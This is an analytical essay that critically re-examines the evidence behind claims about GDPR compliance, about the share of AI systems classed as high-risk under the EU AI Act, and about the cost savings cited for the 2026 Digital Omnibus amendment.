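noyb also tested how companies respond when people use their GDPR rights. Anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, and noyb often sends such requests. When it published the DPO survey, noyb said that companies had failed to answer more than 90% of its requests fully and on time, and it concluded that insiders were too optimistic. noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) gave a more careful count. Of 121 requests, 20 (16.5%) received a satisfactory reply, 65 (53.7%) received an incomplete one and 36 (almost 30%) received none. The widely quoted figure of 83.5% combines the last two groups.

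The announcement describes these as all the requests that noyb sent to companies in eight years, but according to its note on method, noyb included only requests "filed in relation to noyb cases" since 2018, and at most two per company. noyb brings cases against companies that it suspects of breaking the law, many of them big technology firms, and a bad reply to an access request is itself grounds for a case. A company that replied promptly and completely would therefore have been less likely to enter the sample.

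Suppose 1,000 people send requests and half get a proper reply. If 20% of the failed requests and 4% of the others lead to a case, the case files will contain 100 failures and 20 successes. The failure rate is then 83% in the files, compared with 50% among all requests. For a gap this large, failed requests would need to be about five times as likely to end up in the files, which is plausible for an organisation that exists to bring cases.

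noyb was also the judge of whether each reply was adequate, and it published the count while campaigning against a proposal by the European Commission to narrow the right of access. On the other side, it argues that ordinary people would do worse than its clients, because they have no lawyer to send reminders. That may well be true of the companies that noyb pursues. It tells us less about a regional bank or a school. The fair reading is that some large companies have handled access requests badly for years, including companies with automated tools for the job, and that the rate across the economy is unknown.

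The regulators' own check produced much more favourable results. In 2024, 30 European authorities sent organisations in their countries the same questionnaire about access requests, and their joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), combined the results. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right of access by controllers* (2025), one authority rated compliance among the organisations that replied as "very high", eleven as "high" and seven as "average". Ten said that the answers were too varied or too few for a rating.

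Selection skews these ratings in the opposite direction from noyb's. The authorities contacted 13,893 organisations and 1,185 (8.5%) answered. The EDPB lists fear of an investigation among the possible reasons so few replied. Where authorities used the questionnaire in a formal investigation, every organisation replied. Only some authorities asked for internal documents to back up the answers. The questions were mostly about procedures, which an organisation can describe as excellent even if it has never handled a difficult request.

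Most of the organisations that replied had little practice in handling access requests. About 74% reported ten or fewer in 2023, including a few large organisations and some that regulators had received complaints about. The EDPB suspects that some staff don't recognise an access request when they get one. An organisation with that problem would report few requests and no failures, and its DPO might sincerely believe that it respects the right of access.

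The DPOs' 58.9% therefore lies between two measurements, one from a litigant's case files and the other from organisations willing to write to their regulator. Neither measurement refutes it. Researchers could run a better test cheaply by drawing a few hundred companies at random, having ordinary customers send each one a request, and asking lawyers with no stake in the result to grade the replies.

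### What a count of fines can mean

noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculated from EDPB statistics for 2018 to 2023 that on average 1.3% of cases before the national authorities ended in a fine. These cases include complaints as well as investigations the authorities opened themselves. The share was 6.84% in Slovakia and 0.03% in the Netherlands.

noyb presents the low share as proof of weak enforcement. It points out that Spain's authority received 15,128 complaints in 2022 and issued 378 fines, while Spanish police issued 3.7 million speeding tickets. But a speeding ticket follows from a measured offence, whereas a complaint is an allegation. Some complaints are unfounded, and a company may settle others by fixing the problem.

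The share of cases ending in a fine can rank countries in the wrong order. Suppose 1,000 companies break the law in each of two countries. In the first, people file 10,000 complaints and the regulator fines 100 companies. In the second, people file 1,000 complaints and the regulator fines 50. Fines follow 1% of complaints in the first country and 5% in the second, yet an offender in the first country is twice as likely to be fined.

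Cookie banners offer an independent measure of how well companies in each country obey the GDPR. Dimova and colleagues checked archived copies of 11,364 websites in 30 countries for banners with an option to reject tracking, which they treat as a GDPR requirement. Among sites that had a banner throughout, the share with a reject option rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. The table pairs their results with noyb's fine rates for the countries that noyb singled out, except Cyprus, which had too few websites.

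| Country | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 (noyb) | Banners with a reject option, September 2024 (Dimova and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | 43% |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% | 14% |
| Greece | 2.65% | 21% |
| Croatia | 2.54% | 28% |
| Ireland | 0.26% | 40% |
| Sweden | 0.25% | 27% |
| Finland | 0.21% | 44% |
| Poland | 0.18% | 20% |
| France | 0.10% | 42% |
| Netherlands | 0.03% | 26% |

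Compliance on cookie banners averages 26% in the four countries with high fine rates and 33% in the six with low rates. The fine rate is therefore a poor guide to compliance. These figures are not evidence that fining companies makes them behave worse, because some of the samples are small (Finland's 44% is 23 websites out of 52) and the fines cover every part of the GDPR.

A low number of fines can mean that companies obey the rules, that the regulator is weak, or that the public seldom complains, and the explanation differs from country to country. Compliance is an unlikely explanation in the Netherlands, where websites did worse than average on cookie banners. The French regulator, the CNIL, was plainly active. After its 94 orders, it closed cases without fines once the websites had fixed the problems, and it reserved fines for large companies. It imposed only eight sanctions over cookies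 between 2020 and 2022, but they totalled €421 million.

Ireland matters most, because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters there. According to the *2023 DPA report* (2023) by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, the Irish authority closed 83% of the cross-border complaints it received by "amicable resolution". Some complainants presumably got what they wanted, but such a settlement leaves no finding that the company broke the law. The ICCL argues that using it for repeat offenders contravenes EDPB guidelines.

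Totals of fines have their own problems. Dimova and colleagues counted 74 cookie cases with €37 million in fines from Spain's regulator, and 43 cases with €645 million in fines from France's, so the ranking of the two depends on whether one counts cases or money. The law firm DLA Piper warns in its annual tally, the *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), that some fines may be confidential and that companies have successfully appealed others.

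For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 staff members of data protection regulators across all 27 member states. These staff attributed most of the problems they raised to a lack of money, staff or tools. This is also evidence from practitioners, who gain if governments increase their budgets, and the FRA did not fact-check it. noyb replies that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant rise in fines.

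The German study suggests that funding an authority can improve compliance even when it doesn't lead to fines. Each German state funds its own data protection authority, and all of them enforce the same law. Gambato and colleagues found that firms in states with better-funded authorities did better on readability after the GDPR, as did firms in industries that had attracted more scrutiny in the past. Firms seem to have written more clearly because they expected someone to check. If so, the Dutch budget may have led to some compliance that a count of fines would miss.

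### Pressure from inside, and whether fines work

DPOs are most reliable when they describe their own workplaces. In noyb's 2023 survey, 46% said that sales and marketing staff pressured them to limit compliance, and 32% said the same of senior management. When asked who was hard to convince of necessary changes, 56% named the marketing department, 51% suppliers outside Europe and 38.5% senior management.

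A regulator who looks at a finished cookie banner doesn't see the meeting in which the DPO asked for a reject button and marketing refused. These figures are also fairly robust to self-selection. If DPOs under pressure from marketing were twice as likely to answer, the true share would still be about 30%. Agence Europe's *According to EDPB, data protection officers still lack resources and knowledge* reports that a separate survey of DPOs by 25 national authorities found many obstacles still kept DPOs from doing their jobs, including "insufficient resources or expert knowledge".

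The survey also asked what would make companies comply. Of the respondents, 67.4% said a fine against their own company would influence its decision-makers, and 61.5% said even fines against other organisations would. By contrast, 46% said EDPB guidelines were not influential, and 23% found them somewhat influential. noyb later summed this up as "more fines = more compliance" and said "the data shows" it, but the data were opinions about what influences managers. DPOs see their managers react to news of other companies' fines, so the 61.5% figure partly reflects experience. Few can have seen their own employer fined, so the 67.4% figure is mostly a forecast. DPOs also benefit from fines, which make their advice harder to ignore.

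Evidence from France supports the DPOs. The CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020 and gave websites until the end of March 2021 to adapt. Dimova and colleagues found no marked rise in reject buttons after either date. On 31 December 2021, the CNIL ruled against Google and Meta for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. By March 2022, 16% more French websites complied, and a further 22% by September. Nearly all of these sites belonged to companies that the CNIL had not fined, which fits the effect on bystanders that the DPOs described.

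It is one episode, though, and the French sample contained only 81 websites that had a banner throughout, so each of those rises amounts to fewer than 20 sites. Reject buttons also spread in other countries in 2022. The researchers think the French ruling contributed to this, which is plausible because Google changed its banner across the EU, but noyb was also filing complaints about banners in several countries at around the same time. Vincent Toubiana, who co-wrote the study, works at the CNIL. The CNIL's own evaluation cannot rule out other causes either, because it had no comparison group. It found that, among the 1,000 most popular sites in France, the share that placed more than six third-party cookies before the visitor had made a choice fell from 24% to 12% between January 2021 and August 2022.

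Across countries, compliance seems to be more closely linked to guidance than to enforcement. Dimova and colleagues found that, in 23 countries, cookie compliance had a correlation of 0.62 with whether the national regulator had published guidelines and 0.42 with its number of enforcement cases. In the 12 countries with guidelines, an average of 19% of banners had a reject option over the whole period, compared with 10% in the ten without.

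These figures don't refute the DPOs' view. With only 23 countries, chance could easily produce the difference between the two correlations. Austria and Belgium published their guidelines in 2023, too late to explain much of an average that starts in 2018. Regulators that publish guidelines also tend to be the ones that bring cases, and they may work in countries where companies already took privacy more seriously.

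The French fines also don't isolate the effect of fines, because the CNIL was punishing a practice that its guidance had already addressed. A DPO who wants a reject button needs a document that calls for one, and may also need a headline about a fine to get the budget. If asked which of the two influences managers, the DPO will name the fine. In the EDPB's questionnaire, a number of organisations said they had revised their procedures after the EDPB published guidelines on access requests. This is some evidence that guidance has an effect, although the organisations were answering their regulator.

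DPOs seem to have underrated complaints made directly to companies, which respondents rated as not very influential. In May 2021 noyb wrote to hundreds of websites that used OneTrust's banner software, threatening formal complaints if they did not change their banners. By August, 42% had fixed the problems. Dimova and colleagues also found the change in their archive, where the share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. Respondents were probably thinking of complaints from single annoyed customers, which make up most of those that reach a DPO. A letter from an organisation known for taking companies to court has an effect closer to that of a fine.

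## Start-ups on how many AI systems the EU would treat as high-risk

The DPOs who answered noyb had to guess about other people's companies, but founders can answer a narrower question about whether their own product counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The cost of the Act depends largely on the share of AI systems that do. Estimates of that share by officials, founders and lawyers range from 5% to 58%.

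An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety check under other EU laws, such as the rules on medical devices. Or its maker can intend it for one of the sensitive uses that the Act lists in eight areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure. The list names particular uses within those areas, so it covers software that ranks job applicants but not software that books meeting rooms for the personnel department.

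### Where the 5 to 15% came from

In the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal, the European Commission wrote that "no more than 5% to 15%" of AI applications should fall under the high-risk requirements. It used this figure to estimate the cost of the Act. It put compliance at 4–5% of the cost of developing an average system and applied this to a high forecast of AI investment in 2025 (€65 billion), which gave about €3 billion if every system had to comply. It then took 5% and 15% of that total and rounded outward to a range of €100 million to €500 million.

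The estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk was not based on a count. The Commission said it could not estimate the costs precisely because legislators had not yet decided the list of high-risk applications, and it justified the range by saying that the class was for "exceptional circumstances". One page later, it left out the caveat and wrote that 5% to 15% of applications "are estimated to constitute a high risk". The consultants who supplied the cost figures were more open about the uncertainty. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament who wanted the assessment reviewed, quoted their statement that they had assumed a share of 10% of AI investment and that "the actual proportion is unknown".

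The cost estimate rises in step with this assumption. With a share of 25%, the Commission's method would give about €750 million.

### What the founders answered

appliedAI is a Munich organisation that helps companies adopt AI. For appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), 113 start-ups and other AI developers in six EU countries filled in a questionnaire between mid-October and mid-November 2022. National AI associations had passed it on to their networks, so this was an opt-in sample. Respondents had to think of their "flag-ship" use case and say which risk class it was going to fall into. They could choose prohibited, high-risk, information obligation, low or minimal risk, or "I am not sure".

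About 33% of the start-ups (37) classified their systems as high-risk, and roughly another 17% were unsure. appliedAI counted the unsure group in its upper estimate and reported that 33% to 50% of the systems would be high-risk, "way beyond" the Commission's assumption. The upper figure is right only if every unsure founder had a high-risk system. If the unsure founders had high-risk systems as often as the others, the share would be 40% (33% divided by 83%).

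Founders seem much better placed to answer this question than a compliance officer is to say whether AI policy is effective, because they know what their product does and who buys it. They may not know the law, though. appliedAI reported that 65% of the start-ups had "familiarized themselves" with the Act beforehand, but the question on the form was "Have you heard about the AI Act before?" So about 40 of the 113 had apparently never heard of the Act, and two questions later they were applying one of its hardest provisions.

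appliedAI did give them some help. It pointed them to the two relevant annexes and summarised the Act in a paragraph, which said that high-risk AI covered "certain areas of usage, including education, employment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure". A founder with any product for personnel departments could reasonably have ticked "high-risk" after reading that. The Commission had warned against this reading in its impact assessment, where it pointed out that document management is low-risk even in the justice sector.

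Self-selection could also have raised the result. One estimate that appliedAI cites put the number of AI start-ups in Europe at 1,600 in 2019, so most did not take part. If the true share were 15%, start-ups with high-risk systems would have to be 2.8 times as likely to answer as the rest to produce a result of 33%. If it were 25%, 1.5 times as likely would be enough. A founder who expects the Act to apply has more reason to answer a questionnaire about it. Both the founders and appliedAI, which recommended narrowing the high-risk criteria, also stood to gain from a high percentage.

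### The lawyers' turn

A few months later, appliedAI classified systems itself. Its *AI Act* (2023) covers 106 AI systems from a public library of business applications, 8 to 14 from each of ten company departments. Staff judged each system against the drafts the EU institutions were then negotiating, and lawyers commented on the study. The staff classified 19 systems as high-risk (18%), 44 as low-risk (42%) and one as possibly prohibited, and could not decide on the remaining 42 (40%). The high-risk share was therefore between 18% and 58%.

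Nine of the 19 high-risk systems came from human resources. The sample had only one other human resources system, and its classification was unclear. None of the 14 marketing and sales systems was high-risk. Without human resources, 10 of the remaining 96 systems are high-risk, or about 10%, which is in the middle of the Commission's range. So the 18% depends heavily on appliedAI's decision to take roughly equal numbers of systems from each department. Nobody knows what proportion of the AI systems in European companies are in human resources.

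Some systems were unclear because the library described them too briefly, but many were unclear because the drafts were ambiguous. The drafts treated AI that allocates "tasks" to workers as high-risk, for example, but appliedAI could not tell whether a route suggestion to a lorry driver was a task. It thought the answer might depend on what happened to a driver who ignored the suggestion. The drafts also left open whether a phone app that uses the phone's sensors to predict when a lift needs repair was a safety component, since the app isn't part of the lift but people could get hurt if it fails.

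appliedAI also made a remark that helps to explain the founders' answers. After talking to the European institutions, it thought that most of the unclear systems could turn out to be low-risk. But it expected companies in doubt to choose high-risk, to be on the safe side. If more than half of the 42 unclear systems were low-risk, the true share in this sample would be 37% at most. A company that classified its own system could still have reported it as high-risk in every one of those cases.

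Researchers outside appliedAI reached a similar result from a different list. Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, had computer scientists and lawyers use the Commission's 2021 draft to classify AI products and projects listed on a German online platform. They concluded that the Act would regulate about 30% of them and that the rest were low-risk. The high-risk share was lower if the 30% includes systems that only had to tell users they were dealing with a machine. The researchers warned that the list was not representative, and they also found provisions they could not apply with confidence.

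### 628 German start-ups

The group's non-profit arm, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, tried again after the Act became law. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) used software to search the web for descriptions of what 628 German AI start-ups offer and extract 2,451 uses. Five language models each assigned every use to a risk class, and the majority decided. Two people then checked the results and settled disagreements by discussion. The institute counted each start-up once, under its riskiest use.

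The study classified 142 start-ups as high-risk, 147 as having transparency duties and 270 as low-risk. It found no prohibited systems and could not classify 69 start-ups. The headline figure of 25.4% is 142 of the 559 start-ups it could classify, which in effect assumes that the other 69 were high-risk at the same rate. If none of them were, the share is 142 of 628, or 22.6%. If all of them were, it is 211 of 628, or 33.6%, which is barely above the bottom of the founders' range of 33% to 50%.

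The institute reports that its software was 89.6% accurate, meaning that reviewers kept its label for 501 of the 559 start-ups. This isn't an independent test, because the reviewers saw the software's label before giving their own. The software labelled 197 start-ups high-risk, and the reviewers removed 55 of them from that class, 49 of which they considered low-risk. They moved none into it. The software may have missed no high-risk start-ups, or the reviewers may have had less reason to double-check a low-risk label.

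Without the reviewers, the share would have been 197 out of 559, or 35%, close to the founders' 33%. The software overstated the high-risk class by more than a third, even though it had detailed instructions that lawyers had helped to write. Founders with a one-paragraph summary could easily have made the same error.

### Different units, samples and laws

The institute concluded that its result "significantly exceeds" the Commission's assumption, but the two figures measure different things. The Commission estimated the share of all AI applications that would be high-risk, while the institute counted start-ups with at least one high-risk use. The start-ups had about four uses each. If each use independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of start-ups (1 − 0.93⁴) would have at least one. The institute's result is therefore compatible with a 7% share of applications, which is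 well inside the Commission's range.

Independence is unrealistic, because a company that makes one medical device will probably make another. If all of a start-up's uses fell into the same class, the share of applications would also be about 25%. The true share lies between these two estimates. The institute classified each use, so a count would narrow the range considerably, but its report gives only the riskiest use of each start-up.

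Another problem with comparing appliedAI's own figures is that they handle unclear cases differently. The 18% from 2023 includes them in the total, while the 25.4% from 2026 leaves them out. The table treats all three sources the same way.

| Source | What was counted | Legal text | High-risk share if no unclear case is high-risk | Unclear cases left out | All unclear cases high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
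| appliedAI, 2022 survey | Main product of 113 start-ups, by their own judgement | Drafts | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| appliedAI, 2023 classification | 106 systems from ten company departments | Drafts | 18% | 30% | 58% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | Riskiest use of 628 German start-ups | Final Act, without the Article 6(3) exemption | 23% | 25% | 34% |

The high-risk share rose from 18% to 25% between the two classifications in the headline figures, but fell from 30% to 25% when unclear cases were left out of both. Neither change means much, because one sample consists of business applications and the other of start-ups, which are common in fields such as health, where many products are high-risk. The start-ups were also a selected group, since they had either applied for a place in appliedAI's directory or been nominated by its partners, mostly venture capital firms and technology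 companies.

Article 6(3) of the final Act also added an exemption for systems with a listed use that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person to assess. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption. The institute did not apply the exemption because there was no official guidance on it when the reviewers did their work, so 25.4% is probably too high for the Act as it stands.

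To bring the share down to 15%, the exemption would have to cover 58 of the 142 high-risk start-ups, about four in ten, which seems like a lot. The exemption doesn't cover products that are high-risk because of safety law, and the Commission has since proposed to read it narrowly. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, under the Commission's draft guidelines a system wouldn't qualify if it forms part of a larger AI system and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

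### How well practitioners apply the risk classes

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how people in industry classify AI systems. All three work at Siemens, and two are also at the Technical University of Munich. They turned the Act's rules into a web tool with up to eleven questions, starting with whether the Act covers the system, and added definitions, worked examples and an expert's contact details. In the first phase, 11 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff each classified a real AI system from their own work while researchers watched. In the second, 67 employees used the tool alone after a short tutorial, and the software recorded how long they took and which help they opened.

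Schnitzer and colleagues describe several misclassifications but did not count them, so their study has no accuracy rate that could be used to correct the founders' 33%. After the first phase, half of the participants who gave an opinion said they felt confident using the tool without help. In the second, 21 of the 67 (31%) had trouble with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether other EU legislation requires an outside check of the product. Answering it requires knowing the scope of 20 separate pieces of legislation.

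One mistake is directly relevant to the founders' answers: when the tool asked about prohibited practices, several participants considered how someone could misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use. This error puts systems into too strict a class. Other mistakes can make the class too strict or too lenient. For example, an engineer who knows the term "safety component" from EU machinery law may apply that definition to the AI Act without noticing that the term means something different there.

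These participants had a tutorial, definitions and examples, and they worked for a company large enough to have in-house specialists. Founders in appliedAI's survey answered one question about a draft law, so they probably did no better.

### What the founders got right

The founders' figure of 33% was probably too high. The institute's result is lower even though it counted each start-up's riskiest use, which should have produced a higher share than counting the main product. Without the unclear cases, the founders' figure is 40% and the institute's is 25%. Self-selection and the known errors of inexperienced classifiers would also mostly raise the founders' figure. But the institute's start-ups were all German, while the founders' survey covered six countries at an earlier stage of the law, so the size of the overestimate is unknown.

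The case against the Commission's estimate that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk is weaker than appliedAI suggests. The estimate looks too low for start-ups, unless the exemption is very generous. It could still be right for AI applications in general, because most of the AI in use is very different from what start-ups sell. But the Commission never had evidence for it, and founders had good reason to doubt it.

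The survey's most accurate finding was that founders were unsure how the law would classify their systems. About one in six could not say which risk class applied, and when appliedAI's staff tried a few months later, they failed to classify 40% of systems. One start-up complained in the survey that the definitions of high-risk systems were "still too vague", and the experts' case-by-case attempt confirmed this. The unsure answers were better evidence about the drafting of the law than about the number of systems it covered, though someone who read only the headline would have taken them for potential high-risk cases.

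The law is still not fully clear. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline. The guidelines include practical examples. In the Siemens study, examples and definitions were the kinds of help that participants opened most often. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

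Guidelines will not settle every case, because some of the missing information is about the products. One of the 69 start-ups that the institute could not classify sells software that monitors lithium-ion batteries, and its risk class may depend on whether the software performs a safety function. Another analyses people's movements on video, and the reviewers could not tell from its website whether the system can also identify those people. The founders could easily have answered both questions. A better survey would have asked them what their product does and left lawyers to choose the class.

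## Reports of compliance burden and the 2026 amendment of the EU AI Act

Start-ups that could not tell whether the AI Act covered them also complained about what it would cost, and the European Commission cited complaints of this kind when it set out to change the law. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends many EU digital laws. The part about the AI Act took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The other part would change the GDPR and the rules on cookies, data sharing and cyberattack reports. EU governments agreed their position on it only in October 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of the German news site netzpolitik.org.

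### The Commission's €5 billion

The European Commission announced in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) that its package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The calculation is in the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that accompanied the proposal. The Commission multiplied yearly savings of about €1.34 billion by three and added about €1.04 billion in one-off savings. About 60% of the yearly savings come from fewer cookie banners, and about a third (up to €429 million) from changes to the AI Act. The total uses the top of every range. Using the bottom gives €4.6 billion, yet the document's conclusion gives the savings as "at least EUR 5 billion".

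Two items make up nearly all of the AI Act savings. One is the delay of the high-risk duties until technical standards are ready. The Commission started from its 2021 cost estimate of €100–500 million a year, which rested on a guess about the share of systems that are high-risk, and added €100 million for outside checks. It assumed that costs would be 34% higher without standards, which gives an avoidable cost of €68–204 million a year. The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a pledge to follow parts of the Act early.

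That survey ran for two weeks in September 2025 and received 44 responses. Asked how much more compliance would cost without standards, 20% expected a rise of at least 80%, 13.33% a rise of 50–80% and 26.67% a rise of 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. The Commission did not explain how it averaged these answers, but one calculation gives exactly its result:

0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 + 0.40 × 0 = 34

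The average apparently uses the midpoint of each range, 80% for the top group, and zero for the 40% of respondents who gave no figure. If that 40% had expected the same rise as the others, the average would have been 57%. The percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 people answered the question, so the estimated saving of up to €204 million a year is based on figures from either nine or 18 respondents.

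The Commission counted this saving in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029, although its proposal would have ended the delay by August 2028. If the standards exist by then, firms would have had them in 2029 with or without the delay. But the Commission left out the ordinary cost of compliance, which firms also avoid while they wait.

The other item is a saving of €222.75 million a year from the proposal to drop companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 13.5% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI, which is about 222,750 firms. The Commission assumed that the duty cost each of them €1,000 a year beyond the training they would give anyway. In the AI Pact survey, 36% of respondents put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year and 28% put it higher. The Commission chose a much lower figure because it thought the survey had too many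 large companies, which have more staff to train. The Commission was probably right to go lower, but nobody measured the €1,000. At €200 per firm the saving would be €45 million a year, and at €3,000 it would be €668 million.

The case for postponing the duties had much better evidence than these cost estimates and did not depend on them. Many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would supervise the Act, and the technical standards were late. Anyone could check both facts, and practitioners had reported them. In a Commission consultation in spring 2025, AI developers named missing standards and guidance as an obstacle in 62 replies and uncertainty about the Act's scope in 52.

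Support for the Omnibus as a whole is harder to judge. Companies and business associations sent 63% of the 512 responses to the Commission's call for evidence, while NGOs, trade unions and consumer organisations sent 13%. The Commission reported that most respondents "strongly voiced support for the simplification agenda", as one would expect from that mix. Small firms often wanted help more than amendments. When the Commission asked a panel of 106 mostly small businesses what would most ease the burden of the AI Act, 33% chose templates and toolkits and 27% chose free advice, though the question seems to have offered only kinds of support as answers.

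### Savings without costs

The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, its usual study of a proposal's options, costs and benefits. It argued that the changes were technical and left no real alternatives to compare. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, disputes this in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026). It also objects that the Commission counted savings and almost no costs. For example, firms that had prepared early for August 2026 had already spent money and might have to spend more to adapt to the new timetable.

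The Act requires companies to enter a system in a public EU database even if they consider it exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3). The Jacques Delors Centre's best example is the Commission's proposal to drop this requirement, which the Commission estimated would save 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total. The think tank points out that the database was meant to help authorities supervise such systems, so enforcement could become more expensive. The Commission puts the cost of one official at €60,000 a year, so the saving would disappear if authorities in 27 countries together needed about two and a half more officials to find the systems that companies no longer register.

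The Commission accepted that the delay would postpone the benefits for people's rights, but called this proportionate because applying the rules without standards could be impracticable or "extremely costly". It quantified the costs that companies would avoid, but not the harm that job applicants or borrowers might suffer in the meantime.

The EU's Ombudsman had objected to similar shortcuts in an earlier package on sustainability rules. She made a recommendation in November 2025 and closed the case in June 2026 without further inquiries (European Ombudsman, *Ombudsman analysing Commission reply in inquiry related to omnibus package*, 2025). By July 2026, industry was calling the Digital Omnibus too slow and digital-rights groups said it went too far, as Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*.

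### Deloitte's decision-makers

Industry surveys had been reporting burdens since the Act came into force. For Deloitte's *AI Act Survey 2024* (2024), the polling company Civey questioned 500 private-sector decision-makers who dealt with AI at work and had heard of the Act. The online survey ran from 24 July to 14 August 2024. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on such laws, reported that 52.3% of companies "see their innovation capabilities in AI constrained".

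Civey asked how respondents thought the Act would affect opportunities for innovation, and 52.3% expected a negative effect, 18.5% a positive one and 24.2% some of each. The Act came into force during the polling, and its first duties were six months away. Nearly half of the respondents (48.6%) also said their company had engaged with the Act little or not at all. The answers may still be useful as a measure of the Act's reputation.

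Civey used quotas and weights, and Deloitte reported a margin of error of 8.5 to 8.7 points. That is about twice the margin for a random sample of 500, so the weighted survey was about as precise as a random sample of 130. The survey found 52.3%, but the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 61%, even before accounting for bias from who joins an online panel, so the result does not reliably show a majority.

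### The 58% with delayed launches

The most widely repeated figure came from ACT | The App Association, a trade association for small technology firms. ACT hired the pollster TechnoMetrica to survey more than 1,000 such firms in the EU, the UK and the United States. It reported that 58% of EU and UK developers had delayed launches because of regulation and that the average firm lost between €94,000 and €322,000 a year. TechRound's *Experts Comment*, an article on a British start-up site, later cited these numbers as coming from a February 2026 survey and attributed the losses to "legal uncertainty". But ACT had published the numbers in October 2025 and had not measured the effect of legal uncertainty.

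The 58% doesn't measure the AI Act's effect either. It combines EU and UK firms, although the Act is not UK law, and ACT also blames the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms. The AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply. In the American part of the survey, 44% of developers also reported launch delays tied to regulation. The 14-point difference is a better first estimate of what European and British rules add, though American firms mostly described their delays as moderate.

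ACT also reported that six in ten EU and UK firms faced delayed access to the most advanced AI models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, independently found that developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Both results can be right because ACT counted firms and GovAI counted releases. If each release has an 11% chance of delay, a firm that follows eight releases has a 61% chance of meeting at least one delay (1 − 0.89⁸). ACT's figure is therefore weak evidence of how often firms have to wait, or for how long.

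The money figures have a worse problem. TechnoMetrica did not ask firms what they had lost. ACT calculated the losses, and its method note makes it possible to repeat the sum. One part is lost revenue:

$2.15 million median revenue × 29% of firms losing clients × an assumed 5–10% of revenue = $31,000–62,000

The 29% may be too high, since ACT elsewhere describes nearly 30% as the share among firms that had already suffered delays. The other part is the savings that firms miss while they wait for AI tools. ACT multiplied median operating expenses of $1.75 million by the length of the delay (3 to 12 months) and by four shares:

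0.85 (firms that save money with AI) × 0.60 (firms facing delays) × 0.50 (savings that depend on the delayed models) × 0.70 (savings not recovered in other ways) = 0.1785

The formula gives missed savings of $78,000 for three months and about $313,000 for twelve. But for the 85% of firms that report *any* saving, it counts their whole operating budget as saved. In ACT's own survey, the median saving in the EU and UK was 8.9% of costs. Using that figure, the missed savings fall to about $7,000 for three months and $28,000 for twelve. The total loss falls from $109,000–375,000 to $38,000–90,000, so ACT's headline loss is three to four times what its own data support.

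### What DPOs called light work

The Commission said it could not calculate any savings from the GDPR changes. It relied on complaints, including one that companies spend "significant resources" on people who abuse their right to a copy of their data. It proposed letting companies refuse such requests or charge for them, and requiring less proof that a request is excessive.

noyb, the campaign group that had surveyed DPOs in 2023, had asked about workload shortly before. noyb's *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* describes an online survey that ran from 3 to 14 July 2025, four months before the Commission's proposal. noyb recruited through social media and a newsletter with more than 13,000 subscribers and received 1,190 responses. It removed people who had answered less than three quarters of the questions or whose employer was not subject to the GDPR, which left 510. Most were DPOs, data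 protection managers or consultants, and most worked in organisations with at least 500 employees.

These respondents rated access requests as fairly light work and very useful to the public. They rated the rules on automated decisions as exceptionally light work, and did not see reporting data breaches to regulators as a major burden. The Commission later proposed changes to all three. In *GDPR Omnibus* (2026), noyb reported that more than 70% said access requests caused "some", "little" or no work, though "some" could as easily be grouped with the answers reporting more work.

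A bigger reason for doubt is that respondents' answers added up, on average, to far more hours than a realistic working week. noyb had attached a number of weekly hours to each answer on its scale, from "enormous" to "no work". It conceded that the absolute numbers were "clearly inaccurate" but argued that the comparison between tasks should still reflect real workloads.

Exaggeration would not change the ranking of tasks if everyone exaggerated every task by the same factor. Suppose a DPO actually spends eight hours a week on records and six on access requests. If the DPO reports double the time for both, records still rank first, at 16 hours to 12. But if the DPO overstates the time for records by a quarter and doubles the time for access requests, access requests rank first, at 12 hours to 10. Uneven exaggeration might reverse small differences between tasks, but probably not large ones.

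noyb's own results show that the ranking is fragile for another reason. It asked separately about supervising contractors inside and outside the European Economic Area, and neither task came first. noyb notes that the two together would top the list, then warns that adding them may be unfair because respondents overestimated their hours. So the order depends partly on how finely noyb divided the law. It also listed the right of access separately from people's other rights, which makes each look lighter than the whole group. And the tasks overlap, since a DPO who searches the company's records to answer an access request could count the same hour twice.

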